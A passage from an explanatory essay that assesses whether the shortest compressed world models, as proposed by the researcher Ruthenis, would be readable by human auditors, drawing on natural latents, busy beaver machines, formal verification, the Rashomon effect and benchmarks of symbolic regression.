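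The researchers then compared people's helpers with those chosen by several algorithms. They scored each set by how much it would shorten the solutions to the entire sequence, including tasks still to come. In the first experiment, a DreamCoder-style method, which compresses past solutions, did about as well as people. In the second, people's helpers scored higher than those chosen by that method or by the language model GPT-5.2, and came close to the best set that could be chosen with hindsight. Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people compress prospectively, saving what they expect to need.

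That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The scores used the helpers that were most popular across all participants, so they describe the group better than any one person. The researchers also inferred prospective compression from the failure of the alternatives, rather than building a model that predicts future tasks and showing that it behaves as people do.

If they are right, the shortest description of a log may have a different hierarchy from the one an engineer would choose. An engineer who expects a second robot next year might write a function for the distance between robots. The shortest description would leave that function out while the log contains only one robot. People might still be able to follow the compressed model's functions, but participants in the experiment were not asked to read a library somebody else built.

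### Would different minds share the same concepts?

Ruthenis wants the concepts in a compressed model to come from the world, so that people could recognise them. For this he relies on the natural abstractions hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth developed. The hypothesis is that a wide variety of minds learning about the same environment would arrive at much the same concepts. Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules soon amplify any uncertainty about their positions and speeds, until only the energy, volume and number of molecules would still help a physicist or an alien to predict the gas.

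Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell give the idea a mathematical form, the natural latent. In its simplest version, a variable Λ is a natural latent of two observations X₁ and X₂ if

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0 and H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

The first equation means that once we know Λ, neither observation gives any further information about the other. The other two mean that either observation alone is enough to determine Λ. For example, if two cameras watch separate aisles of the warehouse, Λ could be whether the lights are on. Either picture shows this, and if the pictures share no other information, Λ is a natural latent. If a forklift regularly drives from one aisle into the other, the pictures share more information than Λ contains, and the first equation no longer holds.

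Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about an environment using different internal concepts. If one agent's concept at least approximately meets the conditions, the other agent can express that concept in terms of its own. The paper also shows that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee this.

The theorem would help an auditor if its conditions held, but it does not establish that real environments contain many natural latents or that a compression algorithm would find them. It also assumes that the model and the people auditing it make the same predictions, but people would want a powerful world model because it predicts things they cannot. The theorem gives no guarantee about the concepts behind those extra predictions.

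The mathematics is still changing. In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that a theorem Wentworth and Lorell had published about two months earlier was wrong. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proves a replacement that uses a different measure of the distance between probability distributions. The original proof of another result, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, had an invalid step, and a new proof appeared only in August 2026. According to this result, if a natural latent containing some random noise exists, so does one that can be calculated from the observations with comparable error. This helps make models readable because a programmer can write such a calculation as an ordinary function.

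At the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that their theory specifies which information a concept should carry but much less about how to represent it. Legibility depends heavily on representation. The same fact about the warehouse lights could be stored as a variable called `lights_on` or as a pattern spread over a thousand numbers.

A related theory by Sam Eisenstat deals more directly with how a model organises its information. *Condensation* (2025) explains that Shannon's information theory concerns the case where someone has to encode everything. Eisenstat's theory also considers which pieces of a description a reader needs for a particular question, much as a library catalogue shows which books to fetch. A compressed archive can be very short, yet a reader may have to unpack all of it to answer a simple question. If ease of retrieval is part of what makes a concept useful,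 minimising total length is not enough to produce useful concepts.

### Definitions that start from Python

A useful model may well need concepts that people do not have. In an earlier online discussion of AI systems that would write their world models in ordinary language and code, one participant expected a successful model to drift towards alien wordings and connections. Forcing it to stay readable would then make it inefficient. Ruthenis accepts that the best language for the model might be as alien as neural networks' internal encodings. But if engineers measure the model's length in Python, the model must include a definition of that language in Python, and he expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps.

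For example, a model of a busier warehouse might define `gap` as the distance between two robots, `pressure` as a function of all the gaps in an aisle, and `jam` as a condition on pressure. A reader can trace these definitions from `jam` back to coordinates and then forwards again, even though no warehouse worker uses "pressure" in this sense. Ruthenis argues that the shortest model would not define its language through a neural network, because the definition would have to list every parameter.

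However, a short description need not list the model's parameters. Blier and Ollivier's prequential message left out the weights because the receiver trained the network during decoding. A Python training script followed by encoded data is also a definition that starts from Python. Ruthenis could answer that an even shorter symbolic model must exist if the world has the structure he describes. Such a model may exist, but somebody would have to find it before they could choose it over the network for its shorter description.

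Ruthenis's claim about translation has a similar gap. The invariance theorem puts a fixed limit on the bits that a change of language adds, and he infers that the computation needed to make the model interpretable is fixed as well. But the interpreter in the theorem runs the original program without making it any more readable. If a warehouse controller's software existed only as machine code, an engineer could write a Python emulator of its chip, and a colleague could understand every line of the emulator and still be unable to read the software.

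A fixed number of extra bits can also make the search enormously longer. In a blind search through programs in order of length, each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, so an interpreter of only 100 bits would multiply the work by about 10^30. Engineers could avoid this by searching in the alien language and adding the interpreter afterwards, but they would then have the unreadable program they didn't want. A cleverer search might do much better than either, but the theorem does not provide one.

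A larger model takes people longer to review, even if the new language is easy to learn. At ten minutes per definition, a reviewer could learn a language of 50 terms in about a day. Reviewing a model with 100,000 further definitions in that language would take more than eight years of full-time work, although each definition might be simple given those before it.

Ruthenis responds to worries about size by arguing that nobody needs to read everything. One commenter cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which implies that more powerful predictors have to be more complex. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is also far too complex to hold in mind, yet people find what they want in it because it consists of separate articles. This is a good answer for someone looking up a fact, but an auditor searching for a harmful interaction between two rules may not know which articles to open, and no article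 will describe a hazard that the model omits.

### Finding the model

Even if the shortest model were readable, somebody would have to find it or something close to it. Cole Wyeth, who works on algorithmic information theory, objected that Ruthenis's agenda seems to need a revolution in program induction (constructing programs from examples), if not a complete solution to it. Researchers in that field have used neural networks to guide their searches for years and proposed hierarchical representations for decades. Wyeth could not see what Ruthenis would add, and asked whether work on natural abstractions had produced any practical algorithms.

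Ruthenis answered that a problem can look impossible with one field's tools and be manageable with another's. Before cars, travelling at 120 km/h might have seemed to require a revolution in horse breeding. He intends to use ideas from information theory, natural abstractions and deep learning, and only the final output has to be symbolic. He thinks earlier symbolic systems failed because they also tried to learn by searching from one symbolic structure to another, which is slow. This is a reason not to treat past failures as decisive, but it does not identify a method that would succeed. When Wyeth pressed him, Ruthenis offered to give his reasons privately.

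Much still seems to be missing, judging by his own list of open problems. One is to learn a high-level concept from low-level variables, which he considers highly tractable. Another is to recognise a concept when the variables behind it change, as when a robot moves and different grid cells represent it. A third is to sort raw data into comparable examples, for which he has only preliminary ideas. The problems depend on one another, because learning a concept takes many sorted examples, and sorting them requires some knowledge of the concept.

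There is probably no general, efficient way to find the shortest library. Hernandez Cano and colleagues prove that choosing the single best helper is NP-complete even when every program is a flat list of symbols. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Real programs have nested parts and variables, which make the search harder still. Good approximate methods are still possible, and current systems already use greedy ones.

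Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, raised the different objection that a good world model needs an agent with interests to direct its learning. A researcher could study even wrinkled shirts forever, finding theorems in the patterns or testing whether a sheep's diet affects how its wool creases, so something has to decide which information is worth having. Byrnes thinks that only something with wants can do this, and that the problem is worse for inventions because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly.

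Ruthenis replied that people can direct the learning by choosing the data. A model also does not have to store every possible invention, just as a person can imagine a triangular lightbulb without having stored the idea. If combining concepts requires an agent, a human operator could do it. Choosing data that contains no agents could also reduce the risk that the model simulates dangerous ones.

This reply is fairly convincing for a bounded environment such as the warehouse, because the engineers already know what the model is for. But it makes the result depend on their judgement about what to record.

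In September 2025, Ruthenis gave an optimistic estimate of three to five years for the work. As of late March 2026, his list of posts showed nothing in the series after the fourth part, published on 26 September 2025. He has said that detailed designs for powerful compression algorithms should stay private because others could use them to build dangerous AI. The lack of new posts is therefore weak evidence about his progress, but it leaves other researchers without an algorithm to test.

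## When is a short model hard to understand?

Even if engineers had an algorithm that found the shortest model of an environment, people might not understand the result. Ruthenis expects such a model to consist of reusable concepts with simple definitions, and sometimes it would. But shortening a program can remove things that readers rely on, and a program of a few lines can behave in ways nobody can foresee. Even the shortest model may be long if its environment is complicated. And a reader may understand one short model perfectly while other equally short models fit the same data but make different predictions.

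### The same rule in fewer characters

A programmer who wanted colleagues to follow the warehouse robot's battery rule might write this:

```python
def next_charge(charge, loaded):
    if charge == 0:
        return 0
    cost = 2 if loaded else 1
    return charge - cost
```

The following line computes the same thing, with l = 1 for a loaded robot and l = 0 for an empty one:

```python
f=lambda c,l:c and c+~l
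```

In Python, `c and ...` gives 0 if c is 0, and otherwise gives whatever comes after `and`. The tilde turns l into −l − 1, so an empty robot loses one unit and a loaded one loses two. The two versions agree on all 202 combinations of charge and load, so they have the same errors to encode. At 8 bits per character, the first version takes 992 bits and the second takes 184, so MDL selects the second whatever the log contains.

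Most obviously, the short version loses the names, so nothing in `f` refers to a battery. It also no longer separates two facts, the charge used by moving and the extra charge used by carrying a load. The tilde can merge them only because the extra charge happens to be 1. An engineer who learns that a loaded robot really uses 3 units can change one digit in the first version, but has to work out what the tilde does before changing the second. Writing `c-1-l` would have kept the two facts separate and been only one character longer.

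Longer code can also include redundancy that helps people catch mistakes. If a comment gave the loaded cost as 3 while the code had 2, a reviewer would know that one of them was wrong. The shortest program includes each fact only once, which Ruthenis counts as a virtue, but then nothing else in the program contradicts a wrong fact. Both versions above contain the fault with odd charges. A reader of the first can at least see `charge == 0` and wonder about negative numbers, but the second makes that test harder to notice by using only the word `and`.

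Engineers can respond by counting each variable, constant, operator and conditional as one symbol. Long names then add no length, and the comparison becomes 14 symbols against 6. Engineers can also regularise towards readable style by penalising code that is unlike the code people write. For example, they can measure length in bits under a language model trained on published programs, so that common idioms take few bits and a rare trick such as `+~l` takes many. This is still MDL, with a reference language based on human habits.

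For a function this small, the reply removes nearly the whole problem. A language model could expand the short version after the search, and a computer could compare the two versions on all 202 inputs. With larger programs, comparing every input is often infeasible. Names are a problem at any size, because the short version has no descriptive names and whoever expands it has to guess them. If the search had found a variable that equals 1 when the robot is loaded and also when it is climbing a ramp, naming it `loaded` would mislead readers more than leaving it as `l`.

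Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply MDL to the explanation of a model instead of the model itself. They look for the shortest explanation in terms people understand, with a limit on how far it may depart from what the model does. They also derive a condition under which simplifying a model's structure is guaranteed to shorten its explanation for people. However, they acknowledge that an explanation's complexity depends on the reader's goals, prior knowledge and ability to compute. They measure the model's structure to avoid consulting readers, so the guarantee is reliable only to the extent that this measure reflects how complex the explanation is for its readers.

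### Short rules with unforeseeable results

Clearer code does not help much when what the rules do is hard to understand. The standard illustration is the busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó posed in 1962. A Turing machine moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s. For each state and each symbol the machine can read, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or an instruction to halt. Radó asked for the largest number of steps that a machine with n states can take before it halts, if it starts on a tape of 0s. For one to four states, the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

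A five-state, two-symbol Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts can run for at most 47,176,870 steps. There are 21^10 possible tables for such machines, about 17 trillion, so 44 bits are enough to specify one. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that runs this long, but nobody could rule out that another ran longer before halting, and in 1990 Allen Brady predicted that nobody ever would. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the question in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

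*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof covering the 181,385,789 machines left after removing redundant tables. General-purpose algorithms settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 enters a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps. Another has a table that fits in 44 bits, but the proof that it never halts takes almost 7,000 lines.

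A better description can make such a machine much easier to predict. In 1993 Pascal Michel proved that the five-state winner is equivalent to a simple rule that starts with x = 0. If x leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3, it becomes (5x + 18)/3; if the remainder is 1, it becomes (5x + 22)/3; and if the remainder is 2, the process halts. Anyone with a pocket calculator can follow the 15 values of x, from 0, 6 and 16 up to 12,284, where it stops. Brubaker reports in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* that the most notable five-state and six-state machines all have fairly simple descriptions of this kind, which some researchers had not expected. This supports Ruthenis's view that high-level structure is common, though it isn't visible in the machines' tables.

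A simple description isn't always enough, however. One six-state machine, Antihydra, has a table that fits in 56 bits, and whether it halts depends on whether this program does:

```python
number, balance = 8, 0
while balance >= 0:
    balance += 2 if number % 2 == 0 else -1
    number = number * 3 // 2
```

The program starts with the number 8 and a balance of 0. At each step, it adds 2 to the balance if the number is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd. It then multiplies the number by one and a half, rounding down, and stops if the balance is below zero. The first five numbers are 8, 12, 18, 27 and 40, and the balance after each is 2, 4, 6, 5 and 7. A reader can restate every rule and continue the sequence by hand, but nobody has proved whether the program ever stops.

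The program almost certainly runs forever. Suppose even and odd numbers were as random as fair coin tosses, and let r be the probability that the balance ever drops one below its present level. Then r = ½ + ½r³, because an odd number lowers the balance by one immediately, while after an even number it must fall by three. This gives r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62, and the chance of ever falling from a balance of a to −1 is r^(a+1). According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, researchers have simulated 2^38 rounds, about 275 billion, and the balance now exceeds 2^37. If the coin-toss assumption holds, the chance that the program ever halts is below one in 10 to the power of 28 billion. But a fixed rule produces the numbers, and nobody can prove that they will keep behaving like coin tosses.

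AI has made rapid progress on the other six-state machines. BusyBeaverWiki's count of undecided machines, which treats equivalent machines as one, fell from 1,416 in late November 2025 to 608 on 30 October 2026. The September issue of its monthly digest, *TMBR* (2026), names AI solvers as a large factor. Still, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed the sixth value as unsolved in late November, and finding it requires settling whether Antihydra halts.

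No algorithm could settle all such cases. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, if a tool could tell for any world model whether the robot's charge ever falls below zero, it could also tell whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in 1936. An engineer would only need to write a world model that runs the program one instruction at a time and sets the charge to −1 only when the program finishes.

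Rice's theorem concerns all programs, while an auditor usually has one particular program. Many programs are easy to analyze, but some are too hard. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on the social network Mathstodon, pointed to a machine with 230 states that halts if and only if ZFC, the usual axiom system for mathematics, is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no proof from those axioms can show that. The machine's table takes about 4,500 bits, less than twice the length of the warehouse function as plain text.

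Physical environments can have the same difficulty, at least in idealised form. Starr (2026), in *A Single Ball on a Billiard Table Can Theoretically Perform Any Computation*, describes a result by the mathematicians Eva Miranda and Isaac Ramos. The ball travels in a straight line and bounces off each wall at the same angle it arrived. On a table of a suitable shape, its path can reproduce any computation, so no algorithm can determine, for every table and every shot, whether the ball will ever reach a given spot.

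Logical depth, which Charles Bennett defined in 1988, measures how long it takes to compute something from a short description of it. The depth of a string is the running time of the fastest program that prints it and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program, where s is a small allowance. A record of coin tosses is shallow, because its shortest program more or less contains the record and only has to print it. A string is deep if it has a short description but every program of nearly the shortest length takes a long time to print it.

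A model that runs for a long time is not necessarily deep, because a slightly longer program may reach the same result in far fewer steps, as Michel's rule does for the five-state winner. Where no such shortcut exists, an auditor who wants to know the state after a million steps has to do about as much work as running the model.

Auditors rarely need to predict everything a model will do. They can choose a property and use formal verification to prove it, often without tracing any rollouts. A common method is to find a set of states that includes every starting state, excludes every bad state, and that no step can leave. For the battery rule, the natural set is all charges from 0 to 100. The proof fails because the rule takes a loaded robot from a charge of 1 to −1, and this step shows where the fault is. If the last line returned `max(0, charge - cost)`, no step could leave the set, so the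 charge could never be negative, however long the trip.

Almost all the general-purpose algorithms in the proof of the fifth busy beaver value use this method, so it has an excellent record on small programs. Engineers can make it more likely to work by writing world models in a restricted language, with finite ranges and loops of bounded length, so that every check finishes in principle. Verification then removes most of the difficulty for the properties that people think to state, but it doesn't help with any others. It also depends on the proof assistant working correctly, which users have to take on trust, as Blanchard and colleagues note.

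It also does not help people understand why a property holds. In September 2026, Joseph Shunia presented a machine with 120 states that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Two months later Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the AI model Claude, proved the hypothesis, so the machine never halts. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the proof has 17 million lines of computer-checked code. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof could satisfy an auditor who only needed to know that the machine keeps running, but an auditor who wanted to know what would happen after a small change to the machine's table would have learned very little from it.

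### Too much to read

Mathematicians can rely on those 17 million lines without reading them because a computer has checked each step. They mainly need to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly. But the lines of a world model are assumptions about the environment, so people have to check them.

Some environments need long programs to model them, and a program for a single video game can run to about 4,000 lines. In a model of a real warehouse, much of the length would come from largely unrelated facts. Suppose the warehouse stocks 50,000 products, and each product's weight could be any of 1,000 values, unrelated to the other weights. Then no code can state the weights in fewer than about 500,000 bits on average, about 180 times the length of the warehouse function. At 20 seconds per product, a reviewer would need seven weeks to check the list.

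Interactions between products are even harder to check, because if some products are dangerous when stored together, there are about 1.25 billion pairs to consider. The usual answer is hierarchical reading, in which a reviewer reads summaries of the parts first and opens only the parts that matter for the question. For example, if safety depends only on which of nine hazard classes each product belongs to, the reviewer can read the rules for 45 pairs of classes (including each class paired with itself) and then check that the products are in the right classes.

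The second step still involves 50,000 products, so the reviewer would probably check a sample. If a random sample of 300 contains no mistakes, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the products are in the wrong class. That could still leave nearly 500 misclassified products. If one product reacts with another in a way that their classes don't indicate, a reviewer who reads only the class rules will miss the reaction.

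Hierarchical reading therefore works only as well as the summaries of the parts. Gauderis and colleagues propose a strict standard, under which each summary must be detailed enough to reconstruct what its part does, within some tolerance. A reader can combine exact summaries to get the behaviour of the whole model, but small errors in approximate ones may grow. Suppose each summary is off by at most ε, and each part can at most double an error in its input. After ten parts in a row, the error could reach 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 times ε. If each part instead halves incoming errors, the total stays below 2ε.

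When a model has well-separated parts and exact summaries, this lets an auditor skip most of the reading when answering any one question, but much less of it when searching for unknown hazards.

### Equally short models that disagree

A model can be short, clear and easy to predict and still be only one of many that the data support. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Cynthia Rudin, who works on interpretable machine learning, and her colleagues study the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose score is within a chosen margin of the best. Under MDL, a margin of a few bits makes sense. If one description is 3 bits longer than another, then by Bayes' rule its model is only 8 times less probable, and a safety reviewer shouldn't ignore it.

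Suppose the robot's logs come from a single aisle, where it always carried boxes east and returned west empty. The rules "two units if loaded" and "two units if heading east" fit these logs equally well, and they are equally long in a language with a built-in test for each. A planner wants to send a loaded robot nine cells west with 12 units of charge. The direction rule predicts that it will arrive with 3 units left, while the load rule predicts that it will stop after six cells. An engineer would probably find the direction rule odd and question it, but may have no such clue when both rules are plausible.

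The shortest model that fits the data can also be wrong. If engineers measured the robot's power draw only at 1 metre per second, the formulas 40 + 0.6 × mass × speed and 40 + 0.6 × mass would fit equally well. MDL would choose the second because it is shorter. But with a 50-kilogram load at 2 metres per second, the first formula gives 100 watts and the second gives 70.

Error bars on the coefficients would not reveal this. In *Are you sure?*, a survey of methods for measuring uncertainty in symbolic regression, Reuter and Olivetti de Franca (2026) explain that the usual calculation measures uncertainty around the one solution the fitting algorithm reached, not whether another solution would have been better. The engineers could therefore know the 0.6 very precisely while using a formula that leaves out speed. A flat likelihood, where many parameter values fit about equally well, can come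 from limited data or from the form of the formula, and more data helps only in the first case.

When the shortest model is hard to understand, engineers can review a set of models instead. Rudin and colleagues published an algorithm in 2022 that lists all the nearly optimal small decision trees for a data set. Rudin also argues that when the Rashomon set (the models nearly as accurate as the best one) is large, it probably contains some simple models, so engineers can often choose a readable one without losing much accuracy. For general programs, this set is usually far too large to list, so a search can return only a sample.

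An engineer can choose among the sampled models without reading them all. If the logs leave ten independent questions open, with two possible rules for each, there are 1,024 candidate models. A computer can search for situations in which their predictions differ, and the engineer can then say from experience what would happen or try the situation on the real robot. In the aisle, one loaded trip west would be enough to distinguish between the two rules. If each trial eliminates half of the remaining candidates, ten trials leave one.

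This solves much of the problem when at least one candidate model is accurate in the cases that matter. It doesn't correct errors that all the candidates share, such as leaving out people who never appeared in the logs.

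## How well does symbolic regression find accurate formulas?

Engineers can only choose among candidate models that somebody has found. Researchers can test how well symbolic regression finds formulas by generating data from a known formula and checking whether the search recovers it. The results depend heavily on the amount of noise in the data and the number of variables. They also depend on whether success means recovering the same formula or just fitting the data closely.

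### Ways to search

Most symbolic regression programs represent a formula as an expression tree. In the tree for the robot's power draw, 40 + 0.6 × mass × speed, the top node is the plus sign. One branch ends at 40. The other leads to a multiplication, with 0.6 on one side and the product of mass and speed on the other. The usual measure of a formula's complexity is the number of nodes in its tree, which is seven here.

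Genetic programming, the method behind the popular programs PySR and Operon, repeatedly alters and recombines the better trees in a population. A mutation changes part of a tree, for instance by turning a plus into a minus. A crossover swaps branches between two trees. If one tree is 40 + mass and another is 0.6 × mass × speed, replacing "mass" in the first with the whole second tree gives the right formula in a single step. The search usually returns the most accurate formula found at each complexity. Desmond (2025) objects in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* that users then have no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies another node.

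SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Steven Brunton and colleagues introduced in 2016, doesn't search through trees at all. An engineer lists terms that might appear in the equation for how a system changes. For a robot with speed v and motor command u, the list might be 1, v, v², u and uv. The program estimates the robot's acceleration from the log, fits a coefficient to every term and sets the small ones to zero, which might leave

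dv/dt = 2u − 0.5v

This is fast, but SINDy can only combine the terms on the list. If friction depends on the square root of v and that term is missing, more data will not help. Allowing more variables and longer products makes the list grow quickly. Products of up to two variables chosen from four give 15 terms, while products of up to three chosen from twenty give 1,771 (counting powers and the constant term). Noise is also a problem when the acceleration is calculated from differences between speeds. If each speed has an error of 0.01 m/s and the readings are 0.01 seconds apart, the estimated acceleration has an error of about 1.4 m/s².

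A more recent approach trains a transformer on a large collection of formulas with sample data, so it can propose a formula for new data almost immediately. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) shows that three such systems depend on the new data having the same range as the training data. Even for y = x², the systems recovered the formula much less often when the researchers shifted the sample points.

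### Trying every short formula

*Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) removes chance from the search by trying every formula up to a size limit. The user chooses the symbols and the maximum number of nodes in a formula's tree. The main example has eight symbols: a variable x, an adjustable parameter, the reciprocal, +, −, ×, ÷ and powers. The program generates every possible tree shape and fills in the nodes in every valid way. It then looks for duplicates, such as θx and x/θ, which describe the same lines, so that it fits each distinct formula only once. It starts the fitting from up to 30 random points because an optimiser can get stuck at a poor solution. It then scores every way of writing each formula by its description length.

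These symbols allow 22 valid trees with three nodes, 522 with five, 16,302 with seven and 588,562 with nine. Bartlett and colleagues counted 5.2 million valid formulas with up to ten nodes, of which 134,234 were distinct. A full run at this size takes about 200 processor-hours. Desmond estimates that vastly more computing power would raise the limit by only about one node, though a planned rewrite with better algorithms should reach about 13 nodes. The 2022 version also allows only one input variable.

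The score for a formula with k nodes, n different symbols and p parameters is

L(D) = −ln P(D | θ̂) + k ln n + Σ ln cⱼ + Σ (½ ln Iᵢ + ln |θ̂ᵢ|) − (p/2) ln 3

This is the length of a two-part message, in nats. The first term measures the fit, using the parameter values θ̂ that make the data most probable. The second is the length needed to encode the structure, since each of the k nodes is one of n symbols. The third encodes whole numbers that appear during simplification, such as the 2 in 2x.

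The remaining terms give the cost of the parameters. As in MML, the program rounds each parameter to a grid. The best spacing is √(12/Iᵢ), where Iᵢ is the Fisher information. The parameter then costs the logarithm of the number of grid steps between zero and its value, plus ln 2 for its sign. (Rounding also worsens the fit by half a nat per parameter on average, which this formula leaves out.)

Describing the structure of the robot's power formula takes 7 ln 5, or 11.3 nats. Leaving out speed reduces this to 5 ln 4, or 6.9 nats. If the parameters need about the same number of nats in both formulas, speed stays in only if it improves the fit by more than 4.3 nats. It can't if every reading comes from a robot moving at 1 metre per second, but one reading with a 50-kilogram load at 2 metres per second would be enough. The formulas differ by 30 watts at that reading, which is 15 standard deviations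 if the noise is 2 watts, so it would add about 112 nats to the shorter formula's description length.

### Shorter than the standard formulas

Bartlett and colleagues applied the method to the expansion of the universe. They used two data sets, one with 32 expansion rates inferred from the ages of galaxies and the other with 1,590 supernovae. The standard model of cosmology predicts the Friedmann equation, H² = θ₀ + θ₁(1 + z)³, where H is the expansion rate and z is the redshift, which measures how much the expansion has stretched the light from a distant object.

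| Data | Formula for H² | Fit | Structure | Parameters | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | θ₀(1 + z)² | 8.36 | 5.49 | 2.53 | 16.39 |
| Galaxies | Friedmann | 7.28 | 12.48 | 3.76 | 23.51 |
| Supernovae | θ₀(1 + z)^(1 + z) | 706.18 | 6.93 | 5.11 | 718.22 |
| Supernovae | Friedmann | 701.85 | 12.48 | 8.81 | 723.13 |

The Friedmann equation fits both data sets better than the top-ranked formula for each, but its longer structure and extra parameter add more to the description length than the better fit removes. It ranks 39th for the galaxies and 37th for the supernovae. Under Bayes' rule, the top-ranked formulas would be 1,240 and 136 times as probable, respectively. These odds leave out the physical theory behind the Friedmann equation and all other observations, so they are not a reason to abandon it.

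To test whether the method could have found the Friedmann equation, Bartlett and colleagues used the equation to generate artificial galaxy data. With errors of about 20%, as in the real data, the equation ranked first only with around 1,000 measurements. With errors of 5%, ten measurements were enough. More precise measurements therefore helped much more than additional ones. Most of the 150 best formulas are almost indistinguishable up to a redshift of about 1, where most of the data lie, but diverge rapidly beyond it. A planner that used one of these formulas outside the range of the data would be relying on an arbitrary choice among them.

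The results on galaxy dynamics are more worrying. Astronomers can compare the acceleration of stars and gas in a galaxy with the acceleration that the visible matter should cause. Modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND), an alternative to dark matter, predicts how the two are related when accelerations are very low. Desmond reports that the exhaustive search found many formulas with shorter descriptions than the standard MOND ones, and that very few of them behave as MOND predicts at very low accelerations. More of them have the actual acceleration level off at a constant, and the formulas with this behaviour had a combined probability close to 1. But the researchers got the same result from artificial data generated with a MOND formula, so if MOND were correct, the method would still give almost all the probability to formulas with the wrong behaviour.

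The usual formula for the density of dark-matter haloes, the clouds of dark matter around galaxies and clusters, is the Navarro–Frenk–White (NFW) profile. In *Constraining dark matter halo profiles with symbolic regression*, Martín, Yasin and colleagues (2025) generated artificial measurements of 150 clusters from this profile and searched all formulas with up to nine nodes. The NFW profile ranked first when the errors were 5% or less. With errors of 20%, 40% or 60%, a simpler formula that behaves the same way far from the centre ranked first. Typical errors in the two real surveys they consider are about 38% and 60%. The NFW profile stayed in the top ten at every error level, which suggests that a reviewer should look at several formulas near the top of the ranking.

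Short formulas can also look absurd. Cosmologists think that a field drove a burst of rapid expansion in the very early universe, and they have only three measured numbers to constrain its energy. The shortest formula for that energy was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), where φ is the strength of the field. The score increases with the number of nodes and symbols but doesn't depend on how they fit together. For example, the structures sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) and sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) get the same length, though physicists see the second kind far more often.

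Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, therefore trained a small language model on known scientific equations, so that familiar arrangements of symbols get shorter codes. When Desmond's team trained it instead on published theories of the universe's early expansion, the winning formula with one set of symbols was θ₀(θ₁ + log(φ)²), which looks much more reasonable. But Reuter and Olivetti de Franca warn that preferring familiar arrangements can keep a search away from sensible formulas that nobody has written down before.

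### How sure can anyone be of the winner?

An exhaustive ranking shows how close other formulas come to the best one. If each formula's probability is proportional to e^−L, the five best formulas for the supernovae have relative weights of 1, 0.45, 0.44, 0.40 and 0.17, so the best has at most about 41% of the probability. Bartlett and colleagues suggest using these weights to average the predictions of all the formulas, which shows how uncertain a prediction is outside the range of the data. Averaging would not have corrected the error on galaxy dynamics, though, because nearly all the weight was on formulas with the wrong behaviour.

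Other methods rarely provide even this much. In their survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, Reuter and Olivetti de Franca found 18 relevant papers, only four of which calculate confidence, credible or prediction intervals. Some recent methods produce a weighted sample of formulas, but the sample can only contain formulas that the search has visited. Reuter and Olivetti de Franca leave open how to check whether the weights are close to the true probabilities. They also note that MDL tends to rank the right formula highly but is not guaranteed to rank it first.

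### Why searches miss good formulas

In 2022 Marco Virgolin and Solon Pissis proved that symbolic regression is NP-hard, so, like the search for the shortest library, it probably has no efficient general algorithm. A simple case shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose addition is the only operation allowed, and the data consist of one row in which three variables have the values 6, 9 and 20. A formula can match a target of 44, because 20 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 44, but no formula can match 43. This is easy to check with three small numbers, but the general problem of reaching a target by adding numbers from a list is NP-complete.

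The theorem concerns the worst case, and many practical problems may be much easier. But users of a heuristic search usually can't tell whether their problem is one of the easier ones. If each run has a 1% chance of finding the best formula, 100 independent runs will all miss it 37% of the time. In practice nobody knows the chance that a run will succeed, so repeated failure to find a better formula is weak evidence that none exists.

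Desmond illustrates the problem with 100,000 noise-free points from a bell curve with one input variable. The exhaustive search found the formula in a form with seven nodes. Of five other programs, only Operon found it, in a needlessly complicated form with 11 nodes. PySR missed it despite running for ten hours on 24 processor cores. Desmond concludes that most symbolic regression algorithms fail even on very simple problems.

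That is a strong conclusion to draw from one data set. On 40 physics formulas, Kahlmeyer and colleagues found that PySR recovered 96.5% with five samples per variable and all of them with 80. Still, the failures show why it helps to run an exhaustive search first, to check whether the faster program can find short formulas known to exist.

### How often do searches recover known formulas?

SRBench, a common benchmark that William La Cava and colleagues published in 2021, compared 14 symbolic regression methods with seven other machine-learning methods on 252 data sets. It added noise of up to 10% to the data sets whose true formula was known. On the data sets without a known formula, the best genetic programming methods predicted about as well as tree ensembles (which combine many decision trees) and better than a standard neural network. Their models were usually much smaller.

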